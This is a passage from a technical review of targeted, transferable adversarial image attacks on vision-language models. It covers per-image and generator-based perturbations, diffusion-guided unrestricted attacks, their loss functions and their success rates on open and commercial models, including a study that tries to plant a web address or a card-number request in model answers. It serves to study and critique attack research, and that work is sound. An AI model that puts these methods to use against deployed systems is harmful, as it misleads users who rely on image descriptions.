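Ren and colleagues also tested the four attacks on VLMs. They showed each model an altered picture with its altered caption and asked whether the two matched. An attack succeeded if the model answered that they did not. ALBEF was again the surrogate, and the rates are in percent:

| Victim | SGA | DRA | SA-AET | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7 | 50.3 | 52.3 | 68.8 |
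| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6 | 51.1 | 51.4 | 70.6 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 91.1 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 69.0 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 68.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.0 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 45.2 |

SGA, the oldest of the four, beat DRA and SA-AET on all nine VLMs, although both had beaten it in retrieval. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it led DRA by 14 points and SA-AET by 12. The test on the open models used 5,000 pairs, so chance can't explain gaps of that size, even if the five captions of a photograph tend to succeed or fail together.

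Two years of apparent progress therefore disappeared when the victims and the task changed. One likely reason is that researchers kept testing on the same few models. Gao and colleagues chose DRA's settings by its success on TCL and the two CLIP versions, then reported its success on the same models and dataset. This can fit a method to its test victims, much as an adversarial image can overfit its surrogate. Research on classifiers has similar cases. In Wang and colleagues' common test, the older momentum attack MI-FGSM averaged 38.3 percent over thirteen models and defences, while a later attack, AI-FGTM, averaged 36.3 percent.

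There were signs of this on the older models too. In one test, ALBEF had to judge whether a sentence follows from a picture, and the attacks used CLIP-ViT as the surrogate. SGA changed ALBEF's judgement in 33.0 percent of cases, DRA in 32.7 percent and SA-AET in 33.2 percent, so the two successors' gains on retrieval did not carry over. SGA was also three to five points ahead of both successors on TeCoA and FARE, two image-text models trained to resist adversarial pictures.

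The results on TeCoA and FARE may also help explain the reversal on VLMs. If their training makes these two models largely insensitive to the altered pixels, SGA's lead on them must come mostly from its choice of words. The same could be true of the VLMs, since a change of at most two colour levels made using ALBEF probably has little effect on a modern encoder. The replacement words were about equally close to the originals in all three attacks, with an average similarity of 0.94, but this average doesn't measure how often a new word contradicts the picture.

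This also makes the success rates hard to interpret. If the attack changes "a man in a red hat" to "a man in a red boat", a VLM that answers "mismatch" has read both the picture and the sentence correctly, yet the attack counts as a success. Ren and colleagues don't report how often the VLMs reject the original pairs, or the altered captions paired with unaltered photographs. Without those figures, we can't tell from the success rates whether the pictures misled any of the nine models. LLaVA-Mistral-7B rejected at least 90 percent of the pairs under every attack, so it may reject most pairs whether or not they've been attacked.

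For the same reason, the lower rates on the GPT-5 models are weak evidence for Ren and colleagues' conclusion that these models are more robust than GPT-4.1. The prompt told every model to accept small differences between picture and text. The GPT-5 models may have applied this instruction more generously, accepting captions with one odd word. Testing the altered pictures with their original captions would show whether the GPT-5 models also resist the perturbations.

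## Networks trained to generate perturbations

M-Attack and its successors start from scratch for every pair of pictures. Hundreds of steps spent making a beach look like a dog to an encoder do nothing for the next pair. An attacker with many pictures to alter can instead train a generator, a network that takes a picture as input and outputs a finished perturbation. The optimization then adjusts the network's weights θ rather than the pixels of one image:

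$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,x_{\mathrm{tar}}}\Big[\cos\big(f(x+G_\theta(x,x_{\mathrm{tar}})),\, f(x_{\mathrm{tar}})\big)\Big] \qquad \text{with} \qquad \|G_\theta(x,x_{\mathrm{tar}})\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $G_\theta$ is the generator, and the average is over many training pairs. Training takes a lot of compute, but only this stage requires the surrogate's gradients. After training, each new perturbation takes one or a few passes through the generator.

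Universal perturbations, such as those of X-Transfer, take even less compute than a generator, but they don't vary with the input image as a generator's outputs do.

A generator is less likely than a per-image attack to overfit to a single image. But it can still overfit to the surrogate, because exploiting a quirk of the surrogate that works on every image greatly raises the average similarity.

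### Matching photographs instead of a label

The first generators for targeted transfer attacked image classifiers, usually with one network per target class. A network trained for "fire truck" would make any picture look like a fire truck to the classifier. Two early methods, GAP and CDA, trained the generator on the surrogate's score for the target label. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* that this score depends on one classifier's boundaries between classes, which differ from those of other classifiers.

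Their method, TTP, replaces the label with photographs of the target class. The surrogate's outputs for the altered pictures should have the same distribution as its outputs for real fire trucks. If $p_j$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to class $j$ for an altered picture, and $q_j$ is the probability for a target photograph, TTP minimizes

$$\sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j} + \sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

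averaged over many pictures. The sum is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose the surrogate gives a real fire truck 80 percent for "fire truck" and 15 percent for "tow truck". A loss on the label keeps rewarding changes until "fire truck" reaches 100 percent, which no real fire truck may ever do. TTP's loss is lowest when the altered picture also looks a little like a tow truck. TTP applies the same loss to rotated, cropped and recoloured copies, and a further term matches how similar the pictures within a batch are to each other.

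With a pixel budget of 16, these were the shares of pictures, in percent, that a DenseNet-121 classifier assigned to the target class:

| Attack | Surrogate ResNet-50 | Surrogate VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack on one image at a time | 19.4 | 4.6 |
| GAP | 71.7 | 16.2 |
| CDA | 73.6 | 16.3 |
| TTP | 81.6 | 45.8 |

GAP also uses the label, but with ResNet-50 as the surrogate it beat the best per-image attack by 52 points, apparently mainly because it learned from many images. Distribution matching and TTP's other additions mattered more with VGG19, the weaker surrogate. However, the per-image attacks of the time didn't use crop matching, and the comparison covers only convolutional classifiers.

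TTP also works with a surrogate trained without labels, because it needs only the surrogate's features. But Naseer and colleagues trained a new network for each target class, using 1,300 photographs per class. This is impractical for an attacker who wants a VLM to describe an arbitrary target picture.

### How AnyAttack learns without labels

*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by giving the target picture to the network as input. A CLIP encoder, whose weights stay fixed during training, turns the target into an embedding of 512 numbers. A decoder network then turns the embedding into noise within the pixel budget. The attack adds this noise to an unrelated picture and passes the result through the same encoder. Training adjusts the decoder until the resulting embedding resembles the target's.

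Training is self-supervised, so it needs no human labels for the images. If the target photograph shows a dog and the source photograph shows a beach, the embedding to match is the one CLIP has already computed for the dog photograph. Human descriptions still contribute indirectly, because CLIP learned from captions.

Each training batch contains $n$ targets. If $z_i$ is the embedding of target $i$ and $z_i^{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the embedding of the picture with its noise, both scaled to length 1, the pretraining loss is

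$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i^{\mathrm{adv}}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j^{\mathrm{adv}}/\tau)}$$

The loss is low when the dog photograph is more similar to the beach with the dog's noise than to any other altered picture in the batch. A decoder that produced roughly the same noise for every target would have a high loss. Training gradually lowers the temperature τ, which makes the loss depend more on the wrong pictures that are hardest to tell from the right one.

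Zhang and colleagues also add each noise pattern to several different pictures in the batch, so that it doesn't depend on the content of any one of them. This is necessary because the decoder never receives the source picture. For a given target, AnyAttack produces the same noise whatever the source, so the noise is in effect a universal perturbation for that target.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and additional surrogates

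The decoder first trains on the 400 million images in LAION-400M, without their captions. At the published batch size and number of steps, it processes about 940 million images, or more than two passes through the dataset. This pretraining should teach the decoder to handle almost any target, but it uses a single CLIP encoder as the surrogate.

Fine-tuning then adapts the decoder to a smaller dataset, such as COCO, and to a task. For captioning and classification, the loss raises the cosine similarity between each altered picture and its target. For retrieval, the loss also makes each altered picture more similar to its own target than to the other targets. Fine-tuning can also add two auxiliary surrogates trained on ImageNet.

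The table compares AnyAttack with the best of the older attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, at a pixel budget of 16. The retrieval rates are averages over six measures of how often the altered picture matches the target's captions. The classification rate is how often the model relates the altered picture to a sentence as if it were seeing the target. CIDEr here measures how similar the victim model's captions are to the target's.

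| Test | Best older attack | AnyAttack, CLIP only | AnyAttack, with auxiliary surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, CLIP ViT-B/16 (%) | 20.9 | 26.2 | 35.9 |
| Retrieval, CLIP ViT-L/14 (%) | 15.2 | 17.3 | 33.7 |
| Classification (%) | 24.8 | 17.5 | 44.8 |
| Captions, InstructBLIP (CIDEr) | 11.8 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| Captions, BLIP-2 (CIDEr) | 9.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| Captions, BLIP (CIDEr) | 12.4 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
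| Captions, MiniGPT-4 (CIDEr) | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

AnyAttack had the best results on every test in the table when it used the auxiliary surrogates, but without them it beat the older attacks only in retrieval, where the victims are CLIP models like the surrogate. Pretraining on hundreds of millions of images therefore didn't remove the need for several surrogates.

The ablation shows that pretraining still helps, since a decoder trained from scratch did much worse in COCO retrieval than one that was pretrained and then fine-tuned. Pretraining seems to provide variety in the images, while the auxiliary surrogates used in fine-tuning provide variety in the models.

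The caption scores are low in absolute terms. BLIP's captions of clean pictures scored 133 in Lu and colleagues' test, so a score of 13 means its captions of the altered pictures had little in common with the target's.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two commercial models with 100 targets. They gave each model the altered picture and the target's text, and counted a success if the model rated the text highly or partially relevant to the picture. AnyAttack succeeded on 31 percent of targets with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38 percent with GPT-4o mini, while the best older attack reached 5 and 28 percent, respectively. The gap on Gemini is too large to be chance, but the gap on GPT-4o mini could be. This test is easier than open description because the model is given the target's text. Still, AttackVLM scored at most 2 percent, so the models rarely rated unrelated text as relevant.

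### Noticeable noise and weaker transfer

Li and colleagues describe AnyAttack's noise as template-like and easy to notice. At the same pixel budget of 16, the noise changed the average colour value by about 12 levels, compared with 8 for M-Attack. *V-Attack* also reports clear artifacts, including an elephant whose skin took on a giraffe-like texture.

AnyAttack's design probably contributes to this. M-Attack's gradients depend on the source picture, so its perturbation can build on shapes already in it, while AnyAttack's decoder has to produce a pattern strong enough to override any source. In principle, defenders could exploit this. If an attacker adds the noise for one target to many pictures, averaging those pictures should blur their content and leave the shared pattern.

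The second objection is weaker transfer. AnyAttack's scores differ widely between papers, but attacks that optimize each image with random crops have generally done better. Li and colleagues compared ASRs on GPT-4o at three pixel budgets:

| Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 5% | 13% | 42% |
| M-Attack | 26% | 82% | 95% |

On Claude 3.5, M-Attack led by only 6 points with the largest budget. AnyAttack also clearly beat two older per-image attacks, AttackVLM and SSA-CWA, on GPT-4o. The results therefore favour M-Attack, not per-image optimization in general.

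AnyAttack's sharp drop at smaller budgets may exaggerate the weakness of generators. A per-image attack searches for the best perturbation within its budget, while a decoder trained for a budget of 16 has learned patterns of that strength. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Random Starts* with their own generator, SPARK. Scaling down or clipping its perturbations to a budget of 8 gave an ASR of at most 5.3 percent. Training it for the smaller budget gave 22.1 percent, close to the 22.5 percent achieved by PRAF-Attack, which optimizes a perturbation for each image. If Li and colleagues used a decoder trained for a budget of 16 at every budget they tested, part of AnyAttack's drop comes from that mismatch.

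### A generator that sees both pictures

SPARK receives the source picture as well as the target's embeddings from three surrogates. It also borrows from per-image attacks by repeating one network several times, with each pass correcting the perturbation from the previous one. If $h^{(k)}$ is the unrestricted version of the perturbation after $k$ passes,

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + G_\theta\big(x,\, z_{\mathrm{tar}},\, \tanh h^{(k)},\, k\big), \qquad \delta^{(k)} = \varepsilon \tanh h^{(k)}$$

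Here $z_{\mathrm{tar}}$ contains the target's embeddings. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation stays within the budget without projection. Training uses random crops and PRAF-Attack's losses on the surrogates' final and inner layers.

Shahgir and colleagues compared SPARK with other attacks on six open VLMs, using three test sets of 1,000 pairs each. SPARK and the per-image attacks used the same three surrogates. The first set contains new photographs of ImageNet classes from SPARK's training data, the second contains other ImageNet classes, and the third comes from ObjectNet, a separate collection. The last three columns give average ASRs in percent.

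| Attack | Trillion operations per image | Familiar classes | Unseen classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.013 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| SPARK, one pass | 0.161 | 42.2 | 31.6 | 14.2 |
| SPARK, four passes | 0.373 | 53.4 | 40.8 | 19.9 |
| MPCAttack | 56.1 | 48.5 | 44.7 | 31.6 |
| PRAF-Attack | 57.0 | 61.6 | 58.8 | 43.0 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 1,366 | 50.5 | 49.7 | 30.7 |

SPARK's result shows that generators don't have to transfer as poorly as AnyAttack does. On familiar classes, SPARK beat two of the three per-image attacks with about 150 times less computation than the more efficient of the two. M-Attack-V2 might have done better with its own surrogates, which include more CLIP models. The training objective also matters. When Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK with a contrastive loss from MPCAttack, its ASR fell from 53.4 to 41.6 percent.

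SPARK's lead disappears on unseen classes, where it scores 12.6 points lower than on familiar ones, while PRAF-Attack drops only 2.8. The familiar test also favours SPARK because each source class always has the same target class. If training always paired beagles with pianos, for example, SPARK may have learned that combination rather than a general way of turning one picture into another. Its 40.8 percent on unseen classes is therefore a better guide to how it would do on arbitrary pairs.

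One ablation directly supports the distinction between overfitting to pictures and overfitting to surrogates. Shahgir and colleagues replaced the repeated network with four separate ones. The larger model had a lower loss on both its training pictures and held-out pictures. This improvement did not carry over to the victim models, where its ASR was slightly lower, at 50.8 percent instead of 53.4 percent.

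Training the generator took 13.1 million trillion operations, about as many as 230,000 runs of PRAF-Attack with the same surrogates. Because the computation saved on each image has to offset this, a generator makes sense for someone who alters images on a very large scale or can reuse a published network.

SPARK may be more useful as a starting point for per-image attacks, which usually begin with random noise or an unaltered image. Starting from SPARK's output raised PRAF-Attack's ASR on familiar classes from 61.6 to 69.0 percent and M-Attack-V2's from 50.5 to 65.8 percent. The gains were about as large on unseen classes and ObjectNet, where SPARK did worse by itself, so a perturbation can apparently be a good starting point even if it doesn't fool the victim model.

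Part of SPARK's benefit is saved time. Doubling the number of steps shrank its advantage for PRAF-Attack from 7.4 to 3.4 points. With a stronger set of five surrogates, 100 steps from a SPARK start worked about as well as 300 from a random start. Shahgir and colleagues estimate that the time saved would then offset the training time after about 22,000 images.

SPARK also improves attacks on commercial models. Over all 3,000 pairs, it raised five-surrogate PRAF-Attack from 26.2 to 30.6 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 59.9 to 63.9 percent on Claude Opus 5.5, and from 38.5 to 44.6 percent on Gemini 4 Argon. Shahgir and colleagues compared the outcomes pair by pair, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gains.

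### Disturbing an answer and inserting content

A perturbation can change a VLM's answer without making it output what the attacker chose. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured these two effects separately. They picked seven phrases, including a web address and a request for a card number. For each phrase, they optimized an abstract image to make several small open VLMs output the phrase in response to any ordinary question. They then gave each image to AnyAttack's published network as the target and added the resulting noise to seven normal pictures, with a pixel budget of 16.

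Liu and Lao asked the VLMs harmless questions about the clean and altered pictures and compared 6,615 pairs of answers:

| Outcome | Share of answer pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording clearly different, according to a text-comparison program | 66.4% |
| Meaning substantially different, according to a language model | 46.6% |
| Any content related to the chosen phrase | 0.76% (50 answers) |
| The phrase itself or a close equivalent | 0.29% (19 answers) |
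| The phrase word for word, or nearly | 0.03% (2 answers) |

Disturbance was therefore 88 times as common as the loosest form of insertion by the first measure, and 62 times as common by the second. The exact ratio means little, because a VLM may also word its answer differently when a picture contains random noise of the same strength. But the choice of measure can't explain such a large gap. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked the first model's judgements, although Liu and Lao call it a human labeller.

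BLIP-2 affects the averages because it accounts for a third of the pairs and none of its 2,205 answers changed. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 filters out the noise when it compresses each image into a small set of vectors. This is hard to reconcile with earlier tests, in which both X-Transfer and AnyAttack changed BLIP-2's captions. A fault in the test seems at least as likely to explain the complete lack of change. Among the other three models, nearly every answer changed in wording, and 1.1 percent contained something related to the phrase.

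Liu and Lao also conclude that insertion works best on documents and screenshots, where an address or account number fits the picture. The clearest case supports this, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B reporting the chosen web address when shown a screenshot of computer code. But of the 50 answers with any related content, 29 came from the four documents and screenshots and 21 from the three photographs, or about seven per picture in both groups.

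The experiment doesn't test transfer, because every victim model had served as a surrogate for the abstract image. Liu and Lao tried only one unseen model, GPT-4o, once and without success. AnyAttack may still be able to convey the content of a photograph, despite the low insertion rate. Its decoder learned to reproduce what CLIP recognizes in a picture, and CLIP may not recognize a phrase in an abstract image optimized for other models. If so, the phrase would be lost before the decoder produced any noise.

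## Images altered by diffusion models without a pixel budget

The attacks described so far keep the change to each colour value within a pixel budget. In an unrestricted adversarial image, any colour value may change by any amount, but the image must still mislead the model and look like a natural picture.

One reason to drop the pixel budget is that it poorly measures what people notice. Raising every colour value in a photograph by 20 levels exceeds a budget of 16, yet the result looks like the same photograph with a slightly longer exposure. Lettering 8 levels darker than a clear blue sky stays within the budget, but many viewers would spot it because the sky is smooth. The same lettering would be invisible on gravel. The budget limits the largest change but ignores where the changes are and whether they form a pattern.

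A natural appearance is much harder to express as a formula than a limit on pixel changes. Most recent attempts to do this use diffusion models, which have learned from large image collections what pictures usually look like.

### How a diffusion model removes noise

To train a diffusion model, researchers mix pictures with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;n$$

Here $x$ is the clean picture, $n$ is the noise, and $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. For example, at $a_t = 0.64$ the mixture is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. A network learns to predict the noise from the mixture.

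A diffusion model generates a new picture by starting from pure noise, then repeatedly estimating the noise and removing a little of it. To alter an existing photograph, one can add enough noise to hide the fine detail but not the layout, then run the removal steps. The result resembles the original, but the model has regenerated the fine detail.

Subtracting the estimated noise moves the picture in the direction that makes it more probable, given the model's training pictures. Researchers call this direction the score. An attacker can add a second direction to the score at every step, a technique called guidance.

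### How AdvDiffVLM steers the process

Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, use guidance in a targeted attack called AdvDiffVLM. If the source is a beach and the target is a dog, the attack adds some noise to the beach. At each removal step, it also computes how to make the picture more similar to the dog on several CLIP surrogates:

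$$x_{t-1} = D(x_t) + \lambda_t\,\nabla \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j \cos\big(f_j(x_t),\, f_j(x_{\mathrm{tar}})\big)$$

Here, $D(x_t)$ is the result of an ordinary noise-removal step, $\lambda_t$ sets the strength of the guidance, and $w_j$ is the weight of surrogate $j$. The published equation subtracts the gradient, which would steer the picture away from the dog, so the minus sign is probably a misprint. If the gradient adds something that looks like noise, the next noise-removal step will tend to erase it, so what remains should look more like part of a photograph.

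AdvDiffVLM also caps the gradient at every step and runs the whole process several times, each time starting from the previous result. The attack therefore limits the individual steps but not the finished image.

The weights depend on each surrogate's recent progress. If $q_j$ is surrogate $j$'s latest similarity to the target divided by the one before, then, leaving out a constant,

$$w_j = \frac{1}{m}\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{q_i}}{e^{q_j}}$$

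With four surrogates, if one surrogate's similarity rises by 10 percent and the others stay the same, its weight becomes about 0.93 and the others' weights become about 1.03. Guo and colleagues want all the surrogates to advance at the same pace. IAU-FOA instead favours surrogates whose scores have just risen.

Guo and colleagues also tried their rule in an older diffusion attack, which Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *AdvDiffuser* for image classifiers. The rule raised the success rate on four unseen VLMs by only 1 to 3 points over a plain ensemble.

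### The mask

Guidance alone left obvious traces of the target in some areas. AdvDiffVLM therefore uses GradCAM, which maps the parts of a picture a classifier relies on for its label. At each step, the attack picks small squares at random, favoring the important parts, and replaces them with the matching squares of the original photograph at the same noise level. If the source shows a gull on a beach, the attack restores the gull more often than the sand, so more of the change ends up in the sand.

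The mask reduces changes to the main subject but doesn't prevent them, because every part of the picture has some chance of being altered. AdvDiffuser uses the map directly as a mask, which Guo and colleagues think protects the important areas too strongly for an attack on VLMs.

In their ablation, the mask made the pictures look closer to the originals but slightly weakened transfer. They measured closeness with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by their features in a neural network and is 0 for identical pictures. With a single round of the attack, the mask lowered LPIPS from 0.269 to 0.236. Running all the rounds improved transfer but raised LPIPS to 0.293, so using a diffusion model doesn't remove the conflict between a strong attack and a natural picture.

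Other work describes the same conflict. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe in *SCA* that editing a diffusion model's internal version of an image often distorts the image's meaning. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) warns that optimization may raise the success rate by lowering image quality, and proposes handling the two goals in separate stages.

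### Results in 2024 and later

Guo and colleagues compared AdvDiffVLM with SIA-CWA, an attack with a pixel budget that combines SIA's changes to image blocks with CWA's search for flat optima. An attack was counted as successful if the victim model's description mentioned the target's main object. AdvDiffVLM's success rate was 58.6 percent on MiniGPT-4 and 91.2 percent on LLaVA, compared with 47.8 and 89.5 percent for SIA-CWA.

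On commercial models, AdvDiffVLM scored 37 percent on GPT-4V, 17 percent on Gemini, 26 percent on Copilot and 58 percent on ERNIE Bot. It led SIA-CWA by 1 to 8 points, but the test used 100 images, so each of these leads could be due to chance. The difference in speed was clearer. AdvDiffVLM took 139 seconds per image, while SIA-CWA took 732.

Other diffusion-based attacks on vision-language models soon followed. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Highly Transferable Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*. *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks* (2025) introduced another, partly because changes made directly to pixels are easy to perceive and defend against. Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026) presented a third, PSI, in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* and compared it with AdvDiffVLM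 and several attacks with a pixel budget.

Newer attacks have left AdvDiffVLM far behind. The table gives ASRs in percent from three papers that tested it alongside M-Attack, which had a pixel budget of 16:

| Victim | Test published with | Similarity required | AdvDiffVLM | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 0.3 | 2 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.0 | M-Attack | 0.3 | 1 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 | M-Attack | 0.3 | 0 | 29 |
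| GPT-5 | PSI | 0.3 | 13.1 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PSI | 0.3 | 14.9 | 71.4 |
| Grok-4 | PSI | 0.3 | 13.0 | 77.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | PSI | 0.3 | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | IAU-FOA | 0.5 | 5.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | IAU-FOA | 0.5 | 11.6 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | IAU-FOA | 0.5 | 32.4 | 53.5 |

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reports that AdvDiffVLM averaged 15.9 percent across all six commercial victim models and 28.9 percent across six open VLMs. Xiaojun Jia worked on both AdvDiffVLM and IAU-FOA, so the IAU-FOA team probably ran the older AdvDiffVLM attack as intended.

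The results of 0 to 2 percent from Li and colleagues look too low, because the IAU-FOA test required a closer match and still gave higher rates. At the loosest keyword threshold, AdvDiffVLM also scored only 0 to 2 percent, below AttackVLM's 4 to 9 percent and probably below the rate expected by chance. Perhaps the victim models described many of these images only vaguely, or the re-implementation had an error. But M-Attack beat AdvDiffVLM on every victim model in all three papers, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on this test.

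### Does looking natural help an image transfer?

Yao and colleagues argue that it should. The surrogate and the victim have both learned from natural images, so they should largely agree about pictures that resemble those images. They have less reason to agree about strange ones. PSI therefore aims for a high value of

$$p_F(x_{\mathrm{tar}} \mid x')\cdot p_D(x')$$

where the first factor measures how well the altered picture $x'$ matches the target on the surrogates, and the second is the probability of $x'$ among natural images. Nobody can compute the second factor directly, but each noise-removal step should raise it.

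Jianqi Chen (2024), who used diffusion models to attack image classifiers, suggests a further reason. Diffusion models trained on large datasets can also tell objects apart, so a diffusion model may act as an additional surrogate.

The best evidence that altering images with a diffusion model helps an attack comes from tests against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an incoming picture and removes it with a diffusion model. Guo and colleagues found that DiffPure cut SIA-CWA's success rate on LLaVA from 89.5 to 4.0 percent, and AdvDiffVLM's from 91.2 to 18.0 percent. Changes that have already passed through a similar process seem more likely to survive the defence, though AdvDiffVLM still lost most of its effect.

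The evidence on transfer is weaker. When Guo and colleagues used only one CLIP surrogate, AdvDiffVLM raised the similarity between BLIP-2's answers and the target text from 0.493 to 0.528, while SIA, which follows a pixel budget, reached 0.533. With four surrogates, AdvDiffVLM reached 0.644. Natural-looking changes evidently didn't make up for having only one surrogate.

Yao and colleagues' own results support this. They measured naturalness with BRISQUE, which is calculated from each picture alone and is higher for pictures with more noise, blur and similar faults. AdvDiffVLM scored 22.6 and PSI 22.1, so their pictures were about equally clean by this measure. Yet on GPT-5, AdvDiffVLM's ASR was 13.1 percent and PSI's was 78.6 percent. FOA-Attack, with a much worse BRISQUE score of 50.4, reached 75.8 percent.

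The gap between the two diffusion attacks must therefore have another cause, most likely local matching. PSI compares regions of the altered picture with regions of the target, starting with a main object in the target, such as the dog, and gradually widening to the whole image. Yao and colleagues describe M-Attack's random crops as a simple special case of this. PSI also reuses noise computed from the source photograph so that the removal steps keep restoring the beach, but this is meant to make the attack less noticeable rather than stronger.

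PSI's lead over FOA-Attack was only 1 to 3 points on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4. It was larger on Claude 3.5 (21.8 versus 14.6 percent) and on a version of BLIP-2 with a vision encoder trained to resist adversarial images (64.3 versus 54.4 percent). This kind of training usually prepares an encoder for small pixel changes, so an attack without a pixel budget may have an advantage against such an encoder.

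### Comparing these images with budgeted ones

In Li and colleagues' test, AdvDiffVLM changed pixels the most on average and had the lowest keyword rates, so an attacker who cares about pixel distance would have no reason to choose it. It changed colour values by an average of about 16 levels, the most that the budgeted attacks could change any single value. M-Attack's average change was about 8 levels.

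Unrestricted attacks don't try to keep the pixel distance small. The measure that Li and colleagues call imperceptibility would rate a slight brightening of the whole picture as a serious disturbance, so the large average change doesn't show whether people would notice the difference. Part of that change may also come from the diffusion model filling in fine detail, which would happen even without an attack.

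Measures designed to be closer to human perception give conflicting results. In Yao and colleagues' test, AdvDiffVLM's and M-Attack's images were about equally far from the source images by LPIPS (0.214 and 0.209), but AdvDiffVLM's were much cleaner by BRISQUE (22.6 compared with 47.7). M-Attack's success rate was several times higher, but its images had more visible noise if BRISQUE is accurate.

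Yao and colleagues also checked whether the victim's answer included a warning, such as a remark about an "unnatural overlay", when an attack succeeded. On GPT-5, about a third of AdvDiffVLM's successes came with a warning, compared with a quarter of M-Attack's and a fifth of PSI's. A cleaner picture apparently doesn't always make a VLM less likely to give a warning. This test helps judge whether a user would be alerted, but it doesn't measure what people see.

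A fair test of naturalness would need human viewers. Some should see each picture alone and judge whether it has been altered, since people who come across an adversarial image usually have no original to compare it with. Others should see it next to the original. The test should include unaltered photographs, because otherwise a viewer who called every picture altered would get a perfect score. It should also include photographs passed through the diffusion model without adversarial guidance, to separate the traces of the attack from those of the model.

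The viewers should also say what the picture shows, because without a pixel budget, an attack could add a dog to a picture of a beach, and a VLM that reported the dog would be right.

Finally, researchers should compare the attacks at equal visibility. Each attack has a setting that controls its strength, such as the pixel budget for M-Attack or the guidance for AdvDiffVLM. Researchers could adjust these settings until viewers detect the same share of pictures from each attack, such as one in five, and then compare success rates. The comparisons so far set M-Attack's budget at 16 and mostly leave AdvDiffVLM at its original settings, so the attacks differ in both strength and visibility.

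## Whether transferable perturbations paint a visible target

Crop matching and patch losses both make parts of the altered image resemble parts of the target. They may work because the perturbation contains a faint drawing of the target. If the target photograph shows a dog, the small colour changes would add up to a muzzle, an ear and a leg, which any competent vision model would recognize. The surrogate and the victim would then need little in common beyond the ability to recognize a dog.

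Li and colleagues designed M-Attack to produce perturbations with clear details of the target. They argue that VLMs with very different training all learn to identify the main objects in a picture, so such a perturbation should work on all of them. They expect the victim model to ignore or misinterpret a perturbation that lacks these details.

This visible-semantics hypothesis combines three claims: the amplified perturbation shows shapes from the target, people can see those shapes in the altered picture, and the shapes cause the target to appear in the victim model's output. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a dog could be obvious in the amplified perturbation but too faint to see in a beach photo. It could also be visible in the photo but have no effect on the output, if the model responds to some other pattern.

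### Shapes in the amplified perturbation

Li and colleagues plotted perturbations at five times their actual strength and raised sharpness and colour saturation by half. At a pixel budget of 16, the fivefold increase makes the largest changes 80 levels, almost a third of the colour range. They found almost no recognizable content in AttackVLM's perturbations, rough shapes without fine detail in SSA-CWA's and AnyAttack's, and finer detail in M-Attack's.

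This ranking only partly matches the success rates. On GPT-4o, AttackVLM hardly ever succeeded and M-Attack nearly always did, as the hypothesis predicts. But SSA-CWA succeeded only 9 percent of the time, even though its perturbations contained rough shapes. The descriptions also come from researchers who knew which attack had made each perturbation.

Li and colleagues also describe the failed perturbations of earlier attacks as nearly uniform, which could mean the changes cover the whole picture evenly. M-Attack's changes are more concentrated in the centre, but random crops would produce some of that concentration regardless of what the target shows.

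It could also mean that all values between −16 and 16 occur about equally often, and Li and colleagues do compare the values in failed perturbations with a uniform distribution. But this comparison can't detect shapes, because shuffling a drawing's pixels destroys the drawing without changing the distribution of values.

The published perturbation sizes even suggest that M-Attack's values are the most uniform of all. If a change δ is equally likely to take any value between −ε and ε, then

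$$\mathbb{E}\,|\delta| = \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\delta^2} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{3}}$$

Values distributed uniformly within a budget of 16 have a mean absolute value of 8.0 levels and a root mean square of 9.2. M-Attack's perturbations measure 7.7 and 9.2. AttackVLM's measure about 9 and 10, AnyAttack's 12 and 13, and SSA-CWA's 15 and 15, so SSA-CWA pushes most values close to the limit. Two averages can't prove that a distribution is uniform, but these make it unlikely that uniform values distinguish failed perturbations from successful ones.

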